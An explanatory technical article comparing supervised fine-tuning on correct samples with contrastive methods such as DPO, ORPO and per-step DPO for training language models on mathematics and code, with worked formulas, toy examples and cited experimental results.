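# Training language models on correct samples only, or on correct and incorrect samples together

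## What each method does with correct and incorrect samples

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, then fine-tune it for particular work, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. Much of the fine-tuning data now comes from the model itself. A developer has the model make many attempts at a problem with a known answer, then uses a program to sort them into correct and incorrect samples. The developer must then decide what to do with the incorrect ones.

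Developers can discard the incorrect samples and train the model to imitate only the correct ones, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT as imitation of an expert. They add that it depends heavily on the quality of the examples, and that errors can compound once the model encounters situations the examples did not cover. Developers can also train on both kinds of samples, making correct outputs more likely and incorrect outputs less likely. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it for human preferences between pairs of answers, and other researchers have since applied it to answers checked by a program.

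Contrastive training uses more information than imitation does, but it is less obvious whether it makes a better model, or one that stops repeating its mistakes. The first step in answering that is to look at how each method changes the model's probabilities.

### How a model assigns a probability to an output

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the probability of a whole output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Written out in full, the product is

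$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes), and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities they produce.

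An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an output with probability 0.36. A solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.000035. Training therefore uses logarithms, which replace the long product with a sum. Because any long solution has such a small share of the total probability, two competing solutions can both become much more likely at the expense of everything else the model might write.

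### What a checker accepts

In mathematics, a checker usually compares the final answer with a known one. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) defines the checker as a function that returns 1 if the last sentence of a solution answers the question correctly, and 0 otherwise. In programming, a checker runs unit tests, which call the generated code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a widely used test set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. For agents, which are models that act through software tools, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the final state of a database with the state that the task should produce, and searches the agent's messages for the facts that the customer needed.

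These checks cover the result and not the route to it. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. That breaks the shop's policy, and the episode can still pass. A mathematical solution can likewise reach the right number through two errors that cancel. The opposite case is at least as important for training: a ten-step solution with nine good steps and one bad one is, as a whole, an incorrect sample. Working out which step caused the failure is the problem of credit assignment, and a check on the final answer does nothing to solve it. (Step-level pairs, which contrast a good step with a bad one, are an attempt to.)

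The same prompt can produce both correct and incorrect samples because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single sample from their largest Codex model passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts at each problem would yield, on average, 90, 17 and 0.5 correct samples. On the hardest problem, the chance that all hundred attempts fail is about 61%. If they do, imitation has no correct sample to train on, and DPO has none to pair with an incorrect one. Incorrect samples are still plentiful on such problems, which explains much of the interest in using them.

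### Training on the correct samples: SFT and rejection fine-tuning

The SFT loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y^+$ is the example output for prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the loss has one term per token, and minimizing each term raises the probability of that token given the example's earlier tokens. If an accepted solution contains a faulty step, the loss treats that step the same way as the correct ones, so training raises its probability too.

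Rejection fine-tuning is SFT on the model's own outputs after the developer removes the incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes it as the SFT objective with an extra factor that is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so incorrect samples have no effect on the model.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) developed the recipe in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They first used SFT to train a model on the dataset's own solutions, then drew 100 attempts per training question from it at temperature 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the draws are). They removed attempts with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they trained the original model, from before SFT, on the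 dataset's solutions and the kept attempts together. With LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the test questions rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

About 53 of every 100 attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model passed the correctness filter, but only about five of these per question were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model got 89 of 100 attempts right, but fewer than three per question were distinct, and its test accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having overfitted the training questions, so that it kept producing the same solutions. Pooling samples from several models added variety and raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Extra correct samples help mainly when they add new routes to an answer.

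The method is still in use. *Aryabhata* (2025), which trains a model for an Indian engineering entrance examination, sampled four solutions per question and kept those whose final answer matched, which left about 350,000 solutions to around 100,000 questions. It used the incorrect solutions only to decide the order of training, which began with questions the model got right all four times and moved on to those it got right once.

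### Training on pairs: DPO

DPO needs preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same prompt, a chosen output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$. In the original setting a person picks the better output, but in mathematics or code a checker can. DPO also needs a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, normally taken just before DPO begins. The central quantity is the margin, which is how much more the chosen output has gained in log-probability than the rejected output since training began.

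$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and training adjusts it according to a reward $r(x,y)$. Here, training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward expresses it in terms of the model's own probabilities,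 as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then use Bradley–Terry, a standard model of human choice, in which the chance that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the DPO loss, so no separate reward model is needed.

With a checker in place of people, one feature of this derivation looks odd. People disagree, so a preference of 70 to 30 corresponds to a finite gap in reward. A checker always prefers the correct output, and the loss then has no finite optimum: a wider margin lowers it further, forever. What slows training down is the weight in the gradient (the direction and strength of the update):

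$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta m)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen output, as SFT would, and the second term, the negative gradient, lowers the probability of the rejected output. At the start the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the weight drops to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already separates well barely change it. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, since a version without it could make the model degenerate. A smaller $\beta$ makes the update weaker at first, but the update also shrinks more slowly as the margin grows. At $\beta=0.2$, the value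 that Lahlou and colleagues used for mathematics, the strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.1 rather than 0.5, but at a margin of 5 it is still 0.054, eight times its value under $\beta=1$.

The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected outputs, so the chosen output's probability can fall even as the margin widens. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also discusses it.

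### One training step on three answers

In a toy example, a prompt has only three possible answers. The model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.30, and the wrong answers, B and C, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20. The model consists of just three independent logits, one for each answer, and takes one gradient step of size 1.

SFT on A changes A's logit by 1 minus its current probability, and every other logit by minus its current probability, which gives +0.7 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.2 for C. For DPO with A chosen over B, $\beta=1$ and the model still equal to its reference, the weight is 0.5, so the changes are +0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. The method in the last row of the table uses no correct example and lowers the log-probability of B.

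| One step of | Change to logits of A, B, C | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| SFT on A | +0.7, −0.5, −0.2 | 0.564 | 0.283 | 0.153 |
| DPO, A over B | +0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.496 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Penalty on B alone | +0.3, −0.5, +0.2 | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.256 |

With these particular numbers, the logit of B falls by 0.5 in every case, and the cases differ only in what happens to A and C.

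SFT trains only on the correct answer, A, but it also makes the wrong answers, B and C, less likely because the probabilities must add up to one. DPO trains on A as the correct answer and B as the wrong one, and does not change C's logit. Its penalty on B shifts probability from B to both A and C, even though C is just as wrong as B and only happened to be missing from the training data.

The table does not show that SFT beats DPO, because the step size is arbitrary and DPO starts here at half weight. With a step twice as long, DPO would bring A to 0.680 and B down to 0.153, well past SFT's figures. The pattern across the wrong answers is more reliable than the size of the changes.

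A DPO loss near zero also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer gets most of the probability. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference model assigns 0.3 to the chosen answer, 0.2 to the rejected one and 0.5 to a third. A model that assigns them 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though the chosen answer has become less likely and the third now has most of the probability. An SFT loss of zero requires probability 1 on the chosen answer. If each answer had its own independently adjustable logit, DPO training from the reference would never reach this result, because it would leave the third logit unchanged. The example shows that the loss permits this outcome, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models reach it.

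*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a penalty without a correct example raises each remaining logit in proportion to the probability its answer already has. In the table, A was more likely than C, so A gained more. If the correct answer is rare, with A at 0.05, B at 0.50 and C at 0.45, the same penalty on B raises C to 0.665 and lowers A to slightly below 0.050, so the model now favors a different wrong answer. *ExPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for independent logits, that negative gradients alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. A penalty therefore provides information about only one answer, and the model's existing probabilities determine which alternatives gain.

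The two versions also differ in their effect on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. In the original example, SFT lowers entropy from 1.03 to 0.97, and the penalty raises it to 1.08. This agrees with *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which reports that entropy falls quickly with reinforcement on correct samples alone, while reinforcement on incorrect samples alone helps maintain it. The toy case suggests that the penalty's effect depends on A's probability, though. With A at 0.05, the penalty lowers entropy from 0.86 to 0.78, because nearly all the probability it moves goes to C.

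Another defect of a plain penalty on the log-probability is that its downward push on B's logit grows towards a maximum of 1 as B becomes rarer, and the loss has no lower bound. According to *RIFT* (2026), stronger suppression of incorrect samples in this form makes gradients increasingly unstable. For an incorrect sample with probability $u$, it replaces $\log u$ with the linear function $u-1$, whose slope stays constant as $u$ approaches zero. Penalising the probability itself has a similar effect. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a push on a penalised token that is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so the push shrinks as the token becomes rare. In DPO, the push weakens as the margin grows.

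### Why real models depart from the table

A real model has no separate logit for each complete answer. Answers share tokens and depend on the same parameters. This changes the effect of SFT in particular.

SFT on a correct solution can also raise the probability of a wrong solution that begins the same way. Suppose a problem is about a shop that has 4 boxes of 6 eggs and sells 3 eggs. A correct solution starts with 4 × 6 = 24 and then computes 24 − 3 = 21. A wrong one starts with the same multiplication but then computes 24 + 3 = 27. If the model writes the shared first step with probability 0.2, then subtracts or adds with equal probability, and the rest of each solution is certain, each solution has probability 0.10. Suppose SFT on the correct solution raises the probability of the first step to 0.6 and the probability of subtracting after it to 0.7. The correct solution then has probability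 0.42, and the wrong one has probability 0.18. The model is more accurate among solutions that begin with this step, but it is also more likely to make this specific mistake, because the total probability of all other outputs has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4.

DPO on the same pair treats the opening differently. Both outputs contain the opening after identical text, so the upward and downward pushes on it cancel, and the training signal begins at the first token where the solutions differ. This is an advantage of contrastive training when the shared opening is sound. After the split, each output continues from different text, so the cancellation that left C unchanged in the table no longer holds. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* adds that a negative gradient can also spread to outputs outside the pair, depending on how similar they are to the penalised one and how much probability the model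 assigns them.

The best-known observation that SFT can make rejected outputs more likely comes from *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024). They trained OPT-350M on only the chosen replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogue preferences, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected replies. Both rose together, and the rejected replies sometimes ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty, since the SFT loss has a term for the token in the example and none for any other. This explains why nothing holds the rejected replies down, but not why they rise, since softmax already lowers every competing token at the same position, as the table showed. The rise must come from what the rejected replies share with the chosen ones, such as the topic, the phrasing and the general manner of an assistant.

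*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the same effect for right and wrong answers, not just for matters of taste in dialogue. On GSM8K, SFT on the chosen solutions also raised the log-probabilities of the rejected ones and left them close to those of the chosen solutions.

Training on correct solutions does not always make incorrect ones more likely. Yin and colleagues tracked 500 programming examples while training small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters), and report that SFT raised the probability of the preferred solutions and lowered that of the others. They attribute this to probabilities summing to one, but that cannot fully explain the drop, since two long programs that together hold a ten-thousandth of the total probability can both become more likely. A likelier reason that results differ is how much the model still has to learn about the form of the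 task. While it is learning what solutions generally look like, correct and incorrect ones both gain probability. After that, further training on correct solutions mostly teaches it to favor them over incorrect ones. This explanation fits the results, but it is a conjecture.

Hong and colleagues' own answer was to add a mild penalty to SFT. Their method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), minimises

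$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

In ORPO, the odds of an output are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long outputs are not penalized for their length. The SFT term applies only to the chosen output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast between the chosen and rejected outputs (between 0.1 and 0.25 in the ORPO paper's runs on models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters). ORPO has no reference model. The practical difference from DPO is that the SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen output itself, however wide the gap between the two outputs has become.

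### Measuring the result: pass@k and pass^k

Experiments in this field report two different kinds of success, and training can move them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ are correct. To estimate them, researchers draw $n$ attempts per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems:

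$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The bracket $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$. With 10 attempts, 5 of them correct, and $k=2$, there are 45 possible pairs. Ten pairs contain no correct attempt and ten contain two, so pass@2 is 35/45, or 0.78, and pass^2 is 10/45, or 0.22. Chen and colleagues gave the pass@k estimator in 2021, using 200 attempts per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Yao and colleagues added pass^k for work such as customer service, where one success among several failures is not useful. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) defines both metrics for agents in business software, with 507 tasks and 20 trials of each.

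On a single problem, pass@k and pass^k rise and fall together because both depend only on the chance that an attempt is correct. Over a set of problems, one can rise while the other falls. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one of them and never the other. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. With four attempts per problem, the first model has a pass@4 (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) of 0.94 and a pass^4 (the chance that all four are correct) of 0.06, while the second model scores 0.50 on both. Training that turned the first model into the second would leave average accuracy unchanged and raise pass^4 eightfold, but the model would never solve one of the two problems.

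Real models lie in between. In Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on a single try and about 25% on all of eight tries. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. It therefore succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others.

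## Correct solutions alone and step-level contrast in mathematics

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) published an early comparison of the two approaches in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B, first on correct solutions only and then on incorrect ones as well. Both models are now old and the accuracy figures are outdated, but later researchers still build on the paper's explanation of the results.

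Setlur and colleagues used synthetic training problems, written by two much larger commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They showed these models examples from GSM8K and from MATH (a harder set of competition problems) and had them write similar problems with worked solutions. GPT-4 Turbo supplied five problems for every one from Gemini. The datasets ranged from about 8,000 to 128,000 problems.

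### How far correct solutions go

SFT on these solutions reduced the test error rate slowly, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Doubling the data therefore removes about 10% of the remaining errors on GSM8K and about 3% on MATH. If the trends held, halving the error would take about 100 times as much data on GSM8K and about a million times as much on MATH.

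Setlur and colleagues used much the same rejection fine-tuning recipe as Yuan and colleagues, with up to four different correct solutions per problem. The resulting model made fewer errors than an SFT model trained on the same problems, at every dataset size. It did about as well as an SFT model trained on twice as many problems.

Training on self-generated solutions worked better than training on GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 was far better at mathematics than a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain came from having several solutions per problem, but self-generated solutions were still better by more than one percentage point when each problem had only one. Setlur and colleagues point out that the pretrained model already gave the self-generated solutions a higher probability than GPT-4's. They argue that a model tends to memorise text that is hard for it to fit, and that memorised solutions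 carry over poorly to new problems.

Setlur and colleagues next kept the set of problems fixed, at 8,000 or 16,000, and added more correct solutions to them. The error stopped falling, and on GSM8K it eventually rose. Yuan and colleagues had also seen a plateau when their largest model kept producing the same few solutions. Repetition can explain why extra solutions stop helping, but it explains less well why they would do harm.

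### Bad steps inside correct solutions

Setlur and colleagues attribute the problem to the checker, which tests only the final answer and so accepts solutions with wrong steps. In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet. She has half the price, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. The task is to find how much more she needs. A solution from the SFT model correctly adds the gifts to get $45, then wrongly gives the total Betty needs as 100 × 2 = $200, a number it never uses. It then divides 100 by 2 to get $50 and subtracts $45 to reach the correct answer, $5.

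The checker accepts this solution, so SFT trains the model to imitate the line about $200 too. It also trains the model to write the sound next line after the bad one, as if the bad line had helped to produce it. Researchers who study imitation learning call this causal confusion. The model may still reach the right answer on a training problem, but on a new problem it may write a similar line and fail to recover.

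To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues searched incorrect solutions for bad steps, after which the SFT model nearly always reached a wrong answer, and inserted them at random points in correct solutions. The altered solutions still ended in the right answer. A new model trained on them scored lower than the SFT model that had written the solutions, and it often produced more bad steps of the same kind. Per-step DPO, a contrastive method that singles out bad steps (explained below), then raised the new model's accuracy by more than 6%.

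So imitating bad steps can do real damage, at least when there are many of them. The test doesn't measure how many bad steps ordinary correct samples contain, so it supports the explanation for the rising error on GSM8K but doesn't prove it.

A newer result suggests that imitating errors does not always do serious harm. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares training on 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect reasoning traces, the long working that recent models write before they answer. In mathematics, models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones, and achieved 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained model. This may differ from Setlur and colleagues' result because these models were mostly learning a way of working, such as trying an approach and checking it, which incorrect traces also demonstrate. Setlur and colleagues'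 model already knew the format of a short solution, so the bad steps were much of what was left to learn. No experiment here tests this explanation.

### The value of a step

To penalise a bad step, a developer first has to find it. Setlur and colleagues do this with rollouts, which are continuations that a model writes from a given point to the end of the solution. If 7 of 10 rollouts from some point reach the right answer, the estimated value of the solution so far is 0.7. In symbols, the value after step $i$ is

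$$Q(x,\,y_{1:i})=\mathbb{E}_{y_{i+1:L}\sim\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{1:i})}\big[r(x,\,y_{1:L})\big]$$

Here $y_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps in the finished solution, and $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\tilde\pi$ stands for whatever writes the continuation, in the simplest case the SFT model itself. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings about:

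$$A_i=Q(x,\,y_{1:i})-Q(x,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

Suppose a model is asked how much a shop earns if it has 4 boxes of 6 eggs, 3 eggs break, and it sells the rest for $2 each. The right answer is $42. The model solves this problem from scratch 60% of the time, and one of its wrong solutions runs as follows.

| Step | Text | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop has 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. | 0.8 | +0.2 |
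| 2 | The three broken eggs change the number for sale. | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | So there are 24 + 3 = 27 eggs for sale. | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | The shop takes in 27 × 2 = 54 dollars. | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The solution fails at step 3. The multiplication in step 4 is correct. Step 4 also has a value of zero, but its advantage is zero because the value was already zero after step 3. A penalty on the whole answer would make steps 1 and 4 less likely along with the mistake.

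A step's value measures how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from there, and doesn't directly measure whether the step is logically correct. A true statement gets a low value if the model usually goes wrong after it, and a false one gets a high value if the model usually recovers. In Betty's solution, the estimates did single out the line about $200, even though that solution reached the correct answer.

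### Per-step DPO

Setlur and colleagues turned these values into preference pairs. For each problem, they drew eight incorrect solutions from the SFT model and estimated the value after every step. They cut each solution off after the first step with the lowest value and used what remained as the rejected text. In the egg example, the lowest value is 0.0 and first occurs at step 3, so the rejected text consists of steps 1 to 3. The chosen text is a correct solution to the same problem. They then trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO, using the SFT model as the reference.

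*SELF-EXPLORE* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides the method for locating the failing step, which it calls the first pit. The method draws four continuations from each step of a wrong solution and marks the first step from which all four fail. It discards the solution if every step leads to at least one success.

Hwang and colleagues also handle the shared beginning more carefully, moving the steps before the pit into the prompt so that DPO does not directly raise or lower their probability. In the egg example, the prompt would end after step 2. The rejected text would be step 3 alone, and the chosen text would be a complete correct continuation, starting with 24 − 3 = 21. The algorithm that Setlur and colleagues describe instead pairs a truncated wrong solution with a full correct one, which may begin differently. If it does, DPO also lowers the probability of the correct steps 1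 and 2. However, they say that they generated their training data with Hwang and colleagues' procedure, so their actual runs may have avoided this.

Per-step DPO beat both SFT and rejection fine-tuning at every dataset size on both benchmarks. It did about as well as SFT would on eight times as many problems, while rejection fine-tuning matched SFT on about twice as many. Pass@5 also improved.

An eightfold difference in data corresponds to only a modest change in accuracy here, because SFT improves slowly as data is added. By the fitted trends, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and about 10% on MATH. The largest dataset held 128,000 problems, so a direct eightfold comparison is possible only for datasets of up to 16,000. Setlur and colleagues also report no error bars, because they lacked the computing power to repeat the most demanding runs. They argue that a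 consistent trend across dataset sizes partly makes up for this, which is fair as far as the direction of the effect goes.

Ordinary DPO on the same data, with arbitrary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, did no better than SFT on MATH, and adjusting $\beta$ did not fully prevent a decline. Pairing each correct solution with the incorrect one that differed most in wording helped a little, but still did worse than per-step DPO. Setlur and colleagues also measured the average value after each step and found that per-step DPO raised it at every step, while ordinary DPO did not improve the early steps on which the rest of a solution depends.

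The extended version of the algorithm also takes rejected text from correct solutions, by cutting them at their first low-value step, such as Betty's $200. On MATH this lowered the error at every dataset size. The checker's division into correct and incorrect samples is therefore only a rough guide to which text to penalize.

Hwang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with Mistral-7B, Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, and tested the parts of the method separately. The table shows their test accuracies, in percent, for DPO on DeepSeek-Math-7B with different kinds of preference pairs.

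| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole incorrect solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Full correct continuation | First pit only | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| Next correct step only | First pit only | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Full correct continuation | First pit and all later steps | 75.89 | 36.82 |

Training on step-level pairs raises scores by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH. Most of the gain disappears if the chosen text is only one step long, so much of the benefit depends on showing the model how to finish from the step where it went wrong. On GSM8K, most of the gain also disappears if the penalty extends past that step. Hwang and colleagues argue that the later steps are often coherent reasoning from a wrong number, like step 4 in the egg example, and that penalising them makes the model less coherent.

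The comparison with whole answers has a confound, though. The step-level pairs include correct continuations newly sampled from the points where the model had failed, and the whole-answer pairs don't. Some of the gain may come from this extra correct material and not from the more precise penalty. Hwang and colleagues replace the whole-answer pairs with step-level pairs, whereas a related method, Step-Controlled DPO, trains on both.

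### The link to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why step-level pairs should work. They prove that, under certain conditions, DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{1:i-1})\;e^{A_i/\beta}\right]$$

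This method is SFT on the model's own correct and incorrect solutions, with a separate weight for each step. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model's probability for each possible next step is the SFT model's probability times $e^{A/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the egg example, suppose that after step 2 the SFT model subtracts with probability 0.7 and adds with probability 0.3, and that subtracting always leads to the right answer while adding never does. The value after step 2 is 0.7, as in the table, so subtracting has an advantage of +0.3 and adding has an advantage of −0.7. With $\beta=0.3$, the value Setlur and colleagues used for GSM8K, subtracting gets a weight of 2.72 and adding gets 0.097. These weights raise the probability of subtracting from 0.70 to 0.985.

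The proof assumes that both texts in a pair share a beginning drawn from the SFT model and differ only in the next step. The rejected step must also come from the SFT model. The choice between the two steps must be random, with the better step chosen with probability equal to the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the difference in advantage. This randomness makes the optimum finite. In the example, the difference is 1.0, so subtracting would be chosen in about 73% of pairs and adding in the other 27%.

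The algorithm that Setlur and colleagues actually ran departs from these assumptions in several ways:

- It ranks steps by value and never computes their advantages.
- It estimates each value from a single draw of a best-of-five procedure, which writes five continuations and succeeds if any one of them is correct. Each estimate is therefore 0 or 1. A step from which the model succeeds one time in ten gets a 0 in about 59% of cases, although the problem is still solvable from there.
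- The chosen text is a whole correct solution and not a single next step.
- The correct solution always wins, so the loss has no finite optimum.

The theorem is best read as motivation for the method. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the same equivalence for pairs that differ in one step. Its algorithm also departs from what it proves, because the pairs it uses differ in everything after a chosen point.

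The weight $e^{A/\beta}$ is always positive, so this objective only imitates bad steps less, whereas reinforcement learning with negative weights lowers their probability directly. In theory, then, weighted imitation could reach the same model as step-level DPO without any rejected text. Setlur and colleagues tested a crude version. They ranked solutions by their lowest-advantage step, dropped the worst half, and ran plain SFT on the rest, whether the final answer was right or wrong. This beat rejection fine-tuning and removed the harm from adding more solutions. Knowing where the bad steps were therefore helped even without penalising them, though per-step DPO still did better.

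### When the step values mislead

All of this depends on accurate values, and rollouts can give wrong ones. If the model has memorised a bad step together with the right answer that follows it, rollouts from that step succeed and the step looks good. Further training then reinforces the step, which raises its estimated value further.

Setlur and colleagues demonstrated the problem with GPT-2, a small early language model, on an artificial task. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph with two paths leading out from its center, and asks for the path from the center to a given endpoint. Only the first node after the center is hard to predict, since the model can copy the rest from the description. To choose that node correctly, the model has to trace the path backwards from the endpoint. SFT models instead tend to memorize the first node for each training graph, which doesn't help them on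 new graphs.

Here the rollouts and pairs followed the theory closely, and values were re-estimated as the model changed. Per-step DPO sharply cut the error on new graphs when it started from an SFT model trained for 60 or 200 iterations, while further SFT barely changed the error. When it started after 580 iterations, per-step DPO did no better than SFT. By then the model had memorised the training graphs so well that rollouts from the first node nearly always succeeded, so the estimates no longer identified it as a difficult step. Developers who want to train on a model's mistakes therefore have to collect them before SFT makes them hard to detect. Setlur and colleagues likewise sampled for rejection fine-tuning from a model they had trained for only two passes through the data.

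Hwang and colleagues found that sampling more continuations per step did not improve Mistral-7B. Its GSM8K accuracy was 70.96% with 4 continuations and 70.05% with 32. Their rule accepts a step if any continuation from it succeeds, so sampling more makes a step easier to accept. On MATH, the average position of the first pit moved from step 1.86 to step 3.13. They suggest that a step from which the model rarely succeeds may be worth avoiding even if it is technically sound.

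### Newer models

The benefit of step-level contrast has persisted on stronger models, though with a different way of choosing the step. Yu and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was already trained to write long reasoning. Their method resumes from the step with the *highest* advantage and pairs a continuation that succeeds with one that fails. In the egg example, this would be step 1, with an advantage of +0.2, and the pair would contrast two ways of continuing from 24 eggs. This tests the general idea of branching at a well-chosen point more than the first-pit rule.

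The model scored 71.6% on MATH before DPO, 82.4% after ordinary DPO, and 86.8% after DPO with Yu and colleagues' pairs. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American school competition, accuracy was 20.0% with ordinary DPO and 26.7% with their pairs, a difference of only two problems per 30-problem edition. The figures are averages over three training runs. Their method also beat ordinary DPO on MATH for models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

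These results qualify one of the 2024 findings by showing that whole-answer pairs can help. Ordinary DPO, which uses such pairs, gained almost 11 points on MATH. On GSM8K, however, it ended slightly below the untrained model (86.05% against 86.50%), while step-level DPO reached 88.48%.

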